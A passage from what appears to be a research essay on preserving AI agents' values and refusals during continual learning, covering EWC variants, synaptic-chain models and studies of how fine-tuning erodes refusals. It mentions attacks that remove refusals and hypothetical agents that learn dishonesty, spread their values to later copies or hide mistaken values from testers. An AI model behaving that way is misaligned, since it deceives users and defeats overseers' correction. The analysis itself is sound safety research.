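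| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions chosen for similarity to harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful data | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights could change, the overlap scores were clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful data than for the three harmless data sets. But the instructions chosen for their similarity to harmful data had overlap scores much like those of harmless data, yet made both models much more harmful. The mathematics data also had low overlap, but it made Qwen3 almost as harmful as the bad medical advice did. So the score was better at distinguishing the kinds of data than at predicting the harm.

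With adapters, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that adapters introduce new dominant directions that the original model's Fisher matrix does not cover, or that curvature coupling matters more when updates are so constrained. They tested neither idea. If EWC is applied to an adapter, the penalty could therefore be small while refusals disappear. Adapter training did not always increase harm, however. On Llama 3.2, an adapter trained on mathematics or summaries had a harm score of 1.10, compared with 1.11 for the untouched model, which contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

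### Scores that go out of date

EWC computes its scores once, at the anchor. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how the Fisher information behind refusals changes as a model is trained further. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, which raised the attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%. At each stage, they computed the empirical Fisher matrix of each block of weights on 100 requests with refusals as the correct answers. As a control, they did the same for a copy of the model trained on science questions.

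The Fisher information for refusals was concentrated in a few directions. The steepest direction of each block held 49% of the measured information, compared with 27% for science questions. The extra safety training shrank the curvature in the steepest direction about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on the 100 instructions then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's output projection, the matrix that writes the result of the layer's feed-forward block back into the main signal. It continued to fall in the middle layers. For science questions, the last layer's figure rose by a factor of only 1.2.

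Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the "routing" from the model's recognition of harm to its refusal. Part of the change may simply reflect the model's confidence. The empirical Fisher shrinks as a model becomes more confident of the correct answers, so it should fall when a model learns to refuse and rise when it starts to comply. But a change in confidence alone should move the Fisher values in every layer in the same direction, and those in the middle layers moved in the opposite direction from those in the last layer.

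Other evidence suggests that the refusal signal remains in the model after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into scores for the typical first words of a refusal and of a compliant reply. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This resembles the example with w, a and b, where a stronger path to compliance outweighs an intact path to refusal.

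They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin between refusal and compliance. Copies from earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence that late layers matter than the 96.9% figure, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, whatever caused the change. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found something similar by another method. The training examples with the largest gradients tended to push the last layer's weights back toward their values before safety training, while the middle layers showed no such effect. The correlations were modest, at 0.18 to 0.41.

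The broken refusals were also easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 instructions, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0%, and after 5,000 instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. Making the model begin its replies with an apology lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. Both results are consistent with the model still recognising harmful requests, but neither proves that it does. A model may learn to refuse from a few examples whether or not an old mechanism survives, and a reply that opens with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal.

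Guo and colleagues contrast the collapse of refusals with a milder loss of general ability. The contrast holds better for their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose accuracy on the MMLU exam questions dropped from 73.7% to 68.7%, than for the Llama model with the extra safety training, which dropped from 63.1% to 47.2%.

These are inferences from the measurements of a study that did not test EWC. Scores computed just after safety training would come from the stage when the Fisher information is smallest. A penalty strength λ chosen for the original chat model's scores could then be about 100 times too weak, so extra safety training could leave refusals less protected. After 100 harmless examples, the stored scores for the last layer's output projection could be about 11 times too low in the direction that matters most. The scores for the middle layers could be too high, which would restrict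 learning there for little benefit.

This inference is limited because the elevenfold rise occurred in a model trained without a penalty, which had already lost most of its refusals. Under EWC the weights would move less, so the scores might change less. The largest eigenvalue of a block also differs from the diagonal scores that EWC uses.

A study of ordinary skills shows that Fisher scores change during training. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, taught language models 150 invented facts while freezing the attention weights and the top-scoring 35% of the feed-forward weights. When he recomputed the Fisher scores after 40 passes through the data, the new set of top weights shared about two thirds of its weights with the previous set, an overlap of 0.47 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of the difference was noise, since the scores came from only 12 short prompts,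 and a different draw of prompts gave an overlap of 0.69 even without any training.

### Fixed weights that read changed inputs

A value function's outputs can change even when its weights do not. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the agent's world model encodes a certain situation, such as a person in need of help, as (1, 0). The value is 1·1 + 0·0 = 1. If the world model later learns to encode the same situation as (0, 1), the value becomes 1·0 + 0·1 = 0. A penalty on changes to the value weights would stay at zero, because those weights have not changed. If the world model now encodes a different situation as (1, 0), such as a person praising the agent, that situation has the old value of 1.

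The designer of an agent like the one Byrnes describes can protect the whole value function by architecture and leave the world model free to learn. But the meaning of the value function's inputs can change as the world model learns, which weakens this one advantage of the design. Applying EWC to both parts would help, because the weights that encode valued situations would also get high importance scores, though it would slow learning in the world model. New rewards might also teach the agent to set the second value weight to 1, but only if it meets the situation again and gets rewarded for responding well.

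To test the effect of changed inputs, Aguilar took an image network trained to classify photographs, froze 40% or 70% of its units and trained the rest to read house numbers. In one version, he also cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones. With 70% frozen and the connections cut, the best selection of units kept 57.3% accuracy on the photographs, while training the whole network at a low learning rate kept 32.6%. The networks with frozen units reached about 81% accuracy on the house numbers. Without the cuts, the selected units did no better than random ones at 40% frozen and worse at 70%. In this network, choosing the right units to freeze helped only when their inputs were also protected.

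The same cut cannot be made in a language model of the usual design. Its layers read from and write to a shared signal, called the residual stream, so a change in one layer changes the input to the frozen weights in later ones. In the experiment with invented facts, Aguilar measured a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's retention as its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25.

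| What he froze | Accuracy on old tests | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention weights | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention weights and random 35% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention weights and top 35% by Fisher score | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Choosing which weights to freeze by Fisher score worked much better than choosing at random, which supports the kind of score that EWC uses. But freezing the chosen weights did not preserve everything. The remaining loss could come from changed inputs to those weights or from the trainable weights' own contribution to the old skills, and the experiment does not separate the two. Aguilar used a high learning rate to stress retention, and he tested knowledge, not safety.

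Fine-tuning can shift a model's refusal direction, which researchers compute by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recomputed this direction after each stage of fine-tuning on reasoning problems and general dialogue. It drifted from the original in all three models they tested, most sharply during the first pass through the data. The drift was strong in the layers near the output, where Guo and colleagues also found the largest changes.

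*ZO-Act* (2026) tracked the dominant directions in the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during three passes of full fine-tuning on a reading task. In the three layers inspected, the strongest direction hardly changed. This is evidence that fine-tuning does not disrupt all of a network's internal signals. However, the strongest direction probably reflects what most inputs have in common, while a value may depend on a much weaker signal that distinguishes one situation from another.

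A direction can also stay useful after its location changes. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer at which the refusal direction is found. In a Llama 2 chat model that had undergone medical training, writing the original model's direction into the weights of the new refusal layer cut the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, from 31% to 4%. A method tied to the old layer might have missed the new one.

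### Recomputing the scores

Stored scores that go out of date can be recomputed during training. In Aguilar's tests, this made a difference on only some models and only in long runs. His own score, which estimates how much an update would disturb a layer's output, changed less during training than the Fisher scores did. On one model, after 160 passes through the data, freezing by this score kept 0.043 more accuracy than freezing by Fisher scores computed at the start. Recomputing the Fisher scores every 20 passes closed most of the gap. Three other settings showed no clear difference, so recomputing is a reasonable precaution that has not been proven necessary.

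*SafeAnchor* (2026) applies the idea to refusals. It computes the empirical Fisher matrix for an adapter on a set of safety examples, keeps the directions that account for 90% of the total, and updates the set of directions as the model moves from one subject to the next. Trimming this set may discard old safety directions, but the paper reports that the remaining ones stay effective.

Re-estimating the refusal direction during training can also fail. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to do this while fine-tuning a model. The new directions were very unstable and often no longer controlled refusal, so the researchers went back to a fixed direction computed in advance.

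Recomputing the Fisher for EWC is risky once refusals have begun to fail, because the true Fisher will then measure which weights the model's compliance depends on. Keeping the old anchor limits the damage, because the penalty still pulls toward the original weights. Using stored refusals as labels avoids the problem but brings back the weaknesses of the empirical Fisher. It also requires keeping the safety examples throughout training, and a developer who has them can replay them directly, which worked much better than EWC in the tests on refusals.

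### Constraining activations and choosing the data

A constraint on activations addresses changed inputs directly, since it limits what the protected weights read. Du and colleagues penalised change in the size of each activation's component along the refusal direction:

L = L_user + α · Σ |zₜ − z₀|

Here z₀ is the component in the original model, zₜ is the same component during training, and the sum covers every layer and every word of the target answer. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the refusal direction drifted less and the model gave fewer harmful replies, with no loss on the new task. With α at 1 or 2, it gave even fewer harmful replies but gained less from its training. Du and colleagues therefore applied a strong penalty early, when the drift was fastest, relaxed it later, and added 1,000 safety examples.

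The results suggest that drift contributes to lost refusals, but they do not isolate it as the cause, because the penalty also limits other changes along that direction and the extra safety examples work as replay. Earlier tests by Peng and colleagues also support combining a weight restriction with an activation constraint, since the two worked best together. Activation constraints can fail as well, as the LDIFS method did when all the customer's examples taught bad answers.

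Constraining a model's original weights may guarantee little about its behaviour. *RefusalGuard* (2026) freezes all of these weights and trains small modules that edit the activations as they pass through the network. Because these edits could still change the model's behaviour, the method needs an extra penalty to keep them from moving the activations along refusal directions.

Bach and colleagues instead changed the training data. They measured each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on it would change the model, and left out the examples with the largest gradients. These often came from tasks with very short answers, which conflicted with the model's tendency to give long replies. After a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had learned four tasks in turn, its attack success rate was 16.6% with ordinary training, 11.8% when it trained on a random fifth of the data,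 and 6.0% when it trained on the fifth with moderate gradients. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced the rate to 3.0% but also lowered accuracy on the tasks by 1.8 points.

This method needs no importance scores, no anchor and no safety examples. It suits a company that can discard most of its training data, but not an agent that must learn from whatever happens to it. The examples that would change an agent most may also be the ones it could learn the most from.

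### Spreading safety over more of the network

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried to make refusal less dependent on a few neurons before anyone attacked the model. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless versions of similar requests, then froze the most important ones. During further training, they switched these neurons off in stages, starting with the highest-ranked, and rewarded the model for refusing without them. At the end they switched them back on, so the model had both its old way of refusing and a new one.

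The tests covered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One attack, TwinBreak, searches for safety neurons and deletes them, and it repeated the search in the retrained models. The figures below are average harm scores, from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (the most harmful reply).

| Model | Deleting safety neurons: before | After | Removing the refusal direction: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
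| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The method also helped against ten kinds of manipulative prompt not used in training, cutting their average success rate on Llama 3 from 48% to 18%. The models did not become much more likely to refuse harmless questions. On 100 questions that only sound dangerous, refusals rose from two to four in Gemma 2 and stayed level or fell in the other three models.

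These results are good evidence that training can spread refusal over more of a network, but not yet that spread-out refusal survives further training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, and their main tests delete neurons, alter activations or send hostile prompts. Fine-tuning can change every weight at once, so an attacker who uses it does not have to find the neurons that matter.

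Spreading refusal across many weights could make it harder for EWC to protect. When each weight contributes only a little, each gets a low importance score, and the diagonal penalty understates the damage from a small shift in all of them.

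## Consolidating values in a learner that never stops learning

In its original form, EWC needs a task boundary, a known moment when one training phase ends and another begins. EWC stores the anchor and computes its scores at that moment, and its derivation assumes that the network has finished learning the old task. An anchor stored halfway through training would protect a half-learned skill. Synaptic intelligence adds up its scores while the network learns, but it also updates the penalty only at the end of a task, as Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) noted in *Task-Free Continual Learning*.

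An agent that keeps learning while it works may never reach a clear boundary between tasks. Its customers and duties change gradually, and changes in its behaviour also change the situations it meets.

### Importance that fades

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, relaxed the requirement with online EWC. Like Huszár's version, it keeps one anchor and one running total of scores, but it also multiplies the total by a factor γ, slightly below 1, whenever a new task arrives:

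L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ γF*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

F*ᵢ ← γF*ᵢ + Fᵢ

Here θ*ᵢ is the parameter's value at the end of the latest task, F*ᵢ is the running total of the scores, and Fᵢ is the score from that task. With γ = 0.95, a score loses half its weight after about 13.5 tasks.

The learner has to detect that the task has changed, but not identify the new one. Schwarz and colleagues think detecting a change is much easier, because a shift in simple statistics, such as the amount of reward an agent receives, often reveals it. Letting old protection fade also makes room for new learning in a network of fixed size, and it limits the harm if training moved to a new task before the network had properly learned the previous one.

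Schwarz and colleagues trained a network on 50 handwritten alphabets in turn. After one pass, average accuracy was 70.0% with online EWC, 67.3% with the original EWC and 26.2% with no protection, while a separate network for each alphabet reached 88.3%. Online EWC needed about 450,000 stored numbers and the original 11.1 million. The two versions retained performance on the first alphabet about equally well, but in a smaller test on shuffled digits, the original EWC retained the first task better. Schwarz and colleagues had expected this, because once online EWC's anchor moves, nothing holds the network near its older solutions. Both versions limited new learning on Atari games, reaching only about half the score of an agent trained on the new game alone.

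Online EWC also rescales each task's Fisher scores to a common size, so that every task gets equal protection. This would help with values, because when a model is very confident about a behaviour, the scores can otherwise be too small to protect it.

### Consolidating when the loss goes flat

Online EWC still needs a signal that the task has changed, and gradual change may not give one. Aljundi and colleagues adapted MAS to use the loss to decide when to update its importance scores. Their method keeps a short window of recent losses, five in one experiment, and recomputes the scores when the window's mean and variance both fall below set thresholds. Such a plateau suggests that the network has learned what it has recently seen. Before looking for another plateau, the method waits for a peak, which occurs when the window's mean rises more than one standard deviation above its level on the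 last plateau. If the losses on that plateau were 0.21, 0.19, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.18, their mean is 0.20 and standard deviation about 0.014, so a later mean of 0.215 would count as a peak.

The old data are gone by then, so the method computes its importance scores from a buffer of up to 100 of the hardest examples seen so far. It averages each new set of scores with all the earlier ones. Summing the scores, as the original MAS does, would make the penalty so large that training would diverge.

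In one test of the method, a network learned to tell actors apart from six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, shown in order. Without the penalty, its accuracy began to fall after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising and matched that of a network trained once on the same scenes in shuffled order. Its final accuracy was about 8% below that of a network trained many times on the shuffled scenes. On *Breaking Bad*, where the lighting and settings vary more, the penalty at best doubled accuracy. The penalty helped less when the data were already well mixed, and it slowed learning when new examples were more informative than old ones.

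A flat loss is a reasonable sign that a network has learned to recognise faces, but it isn't evidence that an agent's values are good. An agent that has learned to mislead customers for a steady reward also has a low, flat loss. A method that consolidates when the loss flattens would therefore consolidate the habit of misleading.

### How far a protected value drifts

Online EWC and the task-free version of MAS both move the anchor to the network's latest parameters each time they consolidate, which lets many small changes to a value add up. Suppose one weight carries a value. It stands at 1 when the developer consolidates it with strength 9, and each later phase of experience pulls it towards 0 with strength 1. A phase ends at the minimum of

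½θ² + ½s(θ − a)²

where a is the anchor and s is the strength. The minimum is at θ = a · s/(s + 1), so the first phase takes the weight to 0.9.

If the anchor stays at 1, every later phase ends at 0.9. If the anchor instead moves to where each phase ends, and each phase adds its importance of 1 to a strength that starts at 9, the second phase ends at 0.9 × 10/11, or 0.82, and the tenth at 9/19, or 0.47. If the anchor moves but the strength stays at 9, each phase removes a tenth of what is left, and after ten phases the weight is at 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35.

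| Rule | After 1 phase | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor, strength 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Anchor moves, importance accumulates | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Anchor moves, importance accumulates but fades (γ = 0.95) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| Anchor moves, strength stays at 9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| Anchor moves, importance is the average of all estimates | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 |

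The last row uses the averaging rule of Aljundi and colleagues, with every estimate after the first set to 1, as might happen if the agent's daily work rarely involved the value. The average then falls from 9 to 1.8 by the start of the tenth phase, which weakens the protection. The original EWC, with a separate penalty for each phase, would hold the weight at 0.9 because the penalty centred on a weight of 1 never goes away, so the double counting that Huszár criticised is an advantage here.

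The weight would also end up at exactly 0.47 if the network learned from the original training and all ten later phases together, so the drift does not come from a poor approximation. EWC derives its penalty from Bayes' rule, which treats each phase as more evidence about where the weight should be. That makes sense for a fact about the world, but for a value it means that whatever the agent gets rewarded for is evidence about what it should want. A designer who rejects this has a good reason to keep the anchor fixed, although the penalty then loses its Bayesian justification.

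Even with a fixed anchor, the weight only settles where the pull and the penalty balance. A pull of strength 9 would move the weight to 0.5, and a pull of strength 81 would move it to 0.1.

Gradual drift may also give little warning. Bach and colleagues build on an earlier finding that a language model's refusals withstand parameter changes up to a point and then collapse abruptly. If the value in this example failed once the weight fell below 0.5, an agent with a moving anchor and constant strength would pass its tests for six phases and fail them after the seventh.

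### Synapses with several timescales

Brains learn continuously without anyone marking the boundaries between tasks, and theorists have suggested that they may do this through individual synapses that change at several speeds. In the simplest models, a synapse has only a few possible strengths, and new memories quickly overwrite old ones. *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* notes that memory lifetime in such models grows only logarithmically with the number of synapses.

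Fusi, Drew and Abbott's 2005 cascade model gives synapses hidden states. As *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* explains, each synapse is either strong or weak, but it can be more or less stable in either condition. A signal to strengthen a synapse that is already strong can make it more stable, so later signals are less likely to weaken it.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Complex synapses as efficient memory systems*, proposed a broader class of models in which several linked processes run at different speeds. In these models, the number of memories a network can store grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses, whereas in earlier models it grew with the square root. A network with 100 times as many synapses could store nearly 100 times as many memories, instead of 10 times as many.

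Their chain model, published in 2016, works like a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's working strength, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The level uₖ in each later beaker follows

Cₖ · duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁,ₖ (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ,ₖ₊₁ (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

where Cₖ is the width of the beaker's base and the g's are the widths of the tubes on either side. Each base is twice as wide as the one before and each tube half as wide, so each beaker responds about four times more slowly than its neighbour. The slow beakers keep a record of where the weight used to be and pull it back.

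In a chain of only two beakers, with bases of 1 and 2 and both filled to a level of 1, an experience that empties the first makes liquid flow back from the second until both stand at 0.67. After ten such experiences, with time to settle after each, the level is 0.02. A third beaker with a base of 4, also filled to a level of 1, would raise these figures to 0.86 and 0.21. So the chain mostly reverses a brief push, but a persistent one eventually shifts the whole chain, and adding slower beakers only makes this take longer.

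Across a whole chain, a memory's strength falls roughly as one over the square root of its age, so a memory 100 times older is about a tenth as strong. Under online EWC with γ = 0.95, by contrast, an importance score falls to 0.6% of its original value after 100 tasks. But the theory assumes that the changes to a synapse are random and unrelated. A job that rewards dishonesty pushes in the same direction every day, and the theory does not cover that case.

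### Agents with memory at several speeds

Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, gave such chains to agents that learn from reward. Their simplest agent moved around a grid of 100 squares and kept a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action in each square. The reward alternated between two opposite corners, switching every 10,000 episodes. An ordinary agent recovered slowly after every switch. An agent with a chain of three variables for each Q-value was slow after the first switch but much faster after later ones, because the deeper variables still recorded that the reward's new corner had been valuable before.

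A table of Q-values is a value function, so this experiment comes closer than the others to protecting one. But the chain did not stop the agent from changing what it pursued. The working Q-values came to favor the new corner, and only the hidden variables retained information about the old one. An agent built this way might become dishonest when its job rewarded dishonesty, then quickly become honest again once honesty was rewarded.

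The researchers then gave every weight in a small network a chain of 30 variables and alternated training between two games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit. Ordinary agents, at every learning rate tried, struggled or failed to relearn pole balancing after the fruit game. The agent with chains relearned it quickly each time. It could also learn to balance the pole without a store of past experience, which the ordinary agents could not do reliably. Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that an agent that plays well keeps the pole upright and so stops seeing tilted poles, and further training then overwrites what it knew about them. Further training could overwrite a rarely used value in the same way.

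The 2024 review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* says these results suggest that such synapses can reduce forgetting over several tasks. The evidence comes from only a few simple games, with three runs per agent. In early trials with larger networks on Atari games, agents with chains struggled to match ordinary agents. Storing thirty variables per weight would take 240 gigabytes for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 16 gigabytes for EWC's anchor and scores.

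Similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour, so *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) replaced the chain behind each weight with a chain of whole networks. The first network chooses the agent's actions. Each of the seven behind it changes more slowly than the one before, and a penalty on the KL divergence between neighbours keeps their choices similar. Without being told when the task changed, the agent learned to control a simulated humanoid that alternated between small and large legs every million steps. None of the standard agents learned to control both versions. In simulated sumo wrestling, the final agent beat almost all its earlier versions, while several standard agents lost to many of theirs.

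Kaplanis and colleagues found that shortening the longest timescale hurt the agent much more than using fewer networks over the same range of timescales, which suggests that the slowest memory matters most. But when they let the hidden networks act by themselves, all of them got worse soon after each task switch, and the working network nearly always did better. The slow networks steadied the agent's behaviour but did not hold a usable copy of it, so a developer who wanted to recover an agent's original values would still need to store a copy of its parameters.

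### Protecting a value function

These methods could be combined in an agent like the one Byrnes describes, with a separate world model and value function. The design below is an inference from the methods, and none of these experiments tested it. The agent would minimise

L = L_world + L_value + (λ_v/2) Σ_value Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ⁰ᵢ)² + (λ_c/2) Σ_concepts Cᵢ(θᵢ − θ⁰ᵢ)² + (λ_w/2) Σ_world γF*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

θ⁰ is an anchor that the developer stores once and leaves in place, while θ* moves with the agent. The sum marked "value" covers the value function. The one marked "world" is online EWC applied to the world model, including the knowledge behind the agent's skills. The middle penalty also applies to the world model, but its scores Cᵢ measure how strongly each weight affects the encoding of situations that the agent values, since fixed value weights can give new results when their inputs change. A developer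 could compute Cᵢ with MAS.

The anchors differ because experience doesn't test values the way it tests facts and skills. If a belief about a product goes out of date, the agent's predictions fail and it learns the new facts, so the old belief can safely fade. But no failed prediction will show the agent that it was wrong to care about its customers. A fading score would also weaken values the agent rarely uses in daily work, such as refusing bribes.

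Reward keeps pushing on the value function for as long as the agent runs. If the anchor holds a weight at 0.9 while the rewards support 0, the agent makes the same error in every phase. When that error also trains the world model, the easiest way to reduce it may be to change how the agent encodes the situation. The designer should therefore let errors in value update only the value function. Even then, the agent might learn to classify things differently as its concepts develop. It could still value honesty but come to believe that what it tells customers doesn't count as lying.

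This resistance to reward is good if the anchored values are better than the reward function. If the reward function is sound, it corrects the agent's values, and the penalty only delays the correction. If it is flawed, the penalty protects the agent from the flaw. But the anchored values came from the same reward function, so they can be better only because the developer chose the agent's early experience and tested the result. This design therefore makes most sense when early training was well controlled and later experience is not.

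In the slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of beliefs, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge while people hold more tightly to those at the centre, such as logic and fundamental values. Chan asks whether researchers could repurpose EWC or selective replay to give networks "unchanging core beliefs modules", and whether they could make sure that those beliefs were the right ones. Chan leaves both questions open and reports no tests. Chan also cites research showing that people resolve conflicts with their beliefs by inventing extra hypotheses, much as the agent above decides that it isn't really lying.

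### When to consolidate

A penalty protects whatever values are present when the developer stores the anchor, including mistaken ones. Suppose the 1 in the drift example was a mistake, and overseers spend ten phases training the weight towards 0 with strength 1. A fixed anchor still holds it at 0.9. The rules that allow the most drift from a good value also make a bad one easiest for overseers to correct.

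The argument for protecting values early and strongly is that developers lose control over what a model learns after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that safety measures now have a last-mover advantage, because developers apply them after the model has learned nearly everything else. Safety measures lose this advantage when an agent keeps learning on the job, but a fixed anchor would restore some of it.

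Harmless experience can also weaken good values. According to a theory that Bach and colleagues draw on, language models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining because they saw far more text then than in safety training. In their own test, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing either those with the largest gradients or those with moderate gradients. The largest-gradient examples left the model's outputs closer to the pretrained model's (a KL divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for moderate gradients) and further from the safety-trained model's (0.25 against 0.17). This fits the theory but does not prove that pretraining is the cause.

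Some changes in values could also be especially likely to spread. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen that a model copy that wants long-term influence has a motive to pass its values on to later copies. If he is right, the changes that spread most easily would often be dangerous, which is a reason to prevent drift instead of waiting to repair it.

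Protection should start early, but not at the very start of training. An agent cannot value honesty before it has a concept of honesty, and an anchor stored too soon would hold the value function near its untrained state. The policy-consolidation agents seem to have had a similar problem. They learned slowly at first, possibly because every hidden network began as a copy of the untrained one. The earlier agents with chains avoided this by allowing flow back from the deeper variables in stages, after about 1,200 updates for the first link and 630,000 for the tenth. A developer could likewise strengthen the penalty that protects values step by step as the agent passes more tests.

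The case for leaving values open to change begins with Byrnes's point that a learned value function can easily miss what its designer intended. Even good values may give no clear answer in situations that nobody foresaw. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that an agent that reflects on its values might extend its moral concern to animals, which many people would welcome, or conclude that it should kill everyone to end suffering, which almost everyone would find appalling. A strong penalty resists both changes, because it measures only how far the weights have moved. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says the company wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with something in the document after genuine reflection. A heavily protected model might be less likely to come to disagree, even when it would be right to do so.

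Correction by overseers and correction by experience should be treated differently. The penalty is part of the training rule, so whoever controls the training can remove it, retrain the value weights and store a new anchor. The rewards an agent receives on a job cannot do this. A fixed anchor therefore does little harm if overseers notice a mistaken value and still control the training. It does more harm when the correction would have come from a source they did not plan for, such as complaints from users or the agent's own discovery that it had misjudged someone.

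Much therefore depends on whether overseers notice mistakes. Chan argues that present evaluations cost too much to run continually on a model that keeps changing, and that a model could overfit to repeated tests. One of Chan's suggestions is to test whether a behaviour stays the same when circumstances change in ways that should not affect it. A self-driving car, for instance, should respect traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Such a test suits values better than a fixed list of correct answers, because it allows the agent's knowledge to change.

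The full system in *Progress & Compress* has a natural place for such tests. It uses two networks, the first of which learns each new task without any penalty. Training then transfers its behaviour to the second, which holds everything learned so far, while online EWC protects the older skills. Overseers could test the first network before each transfer and discard what it had learned if its values had changed. This use is again an inference, since Schwarz and colleagues tested the system only on skills.

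A developer could also avoid choosing a single moment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a protocol in which a model gets a little character training each day before it goes back to work. In the drift example with a moving anchor of constant strength, adding a pull of strength 1 towards the original value in every phase leaves the weight at 0.57 after ten phases instead of 0.35. In the long run it settles at 0.5. Daily training can preserve a value only if it outweighs what the model learns on the job, and the developer has to keep it up for as long as the model learns.

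Strong protection seems the better choice if the developer has tested the agent's values and keeps control of its training, since overseers can still lift the penalty to fix a mistake. Without that control, a fixed anchor could make a mistake very hard to undo. The agent's willingness to accept correction most deserves early protection, because overseers rely on it when they correct anything else. An agent that lost this willingness might hide its mistaken values during testing, so overseers would not know to lift the penalty.
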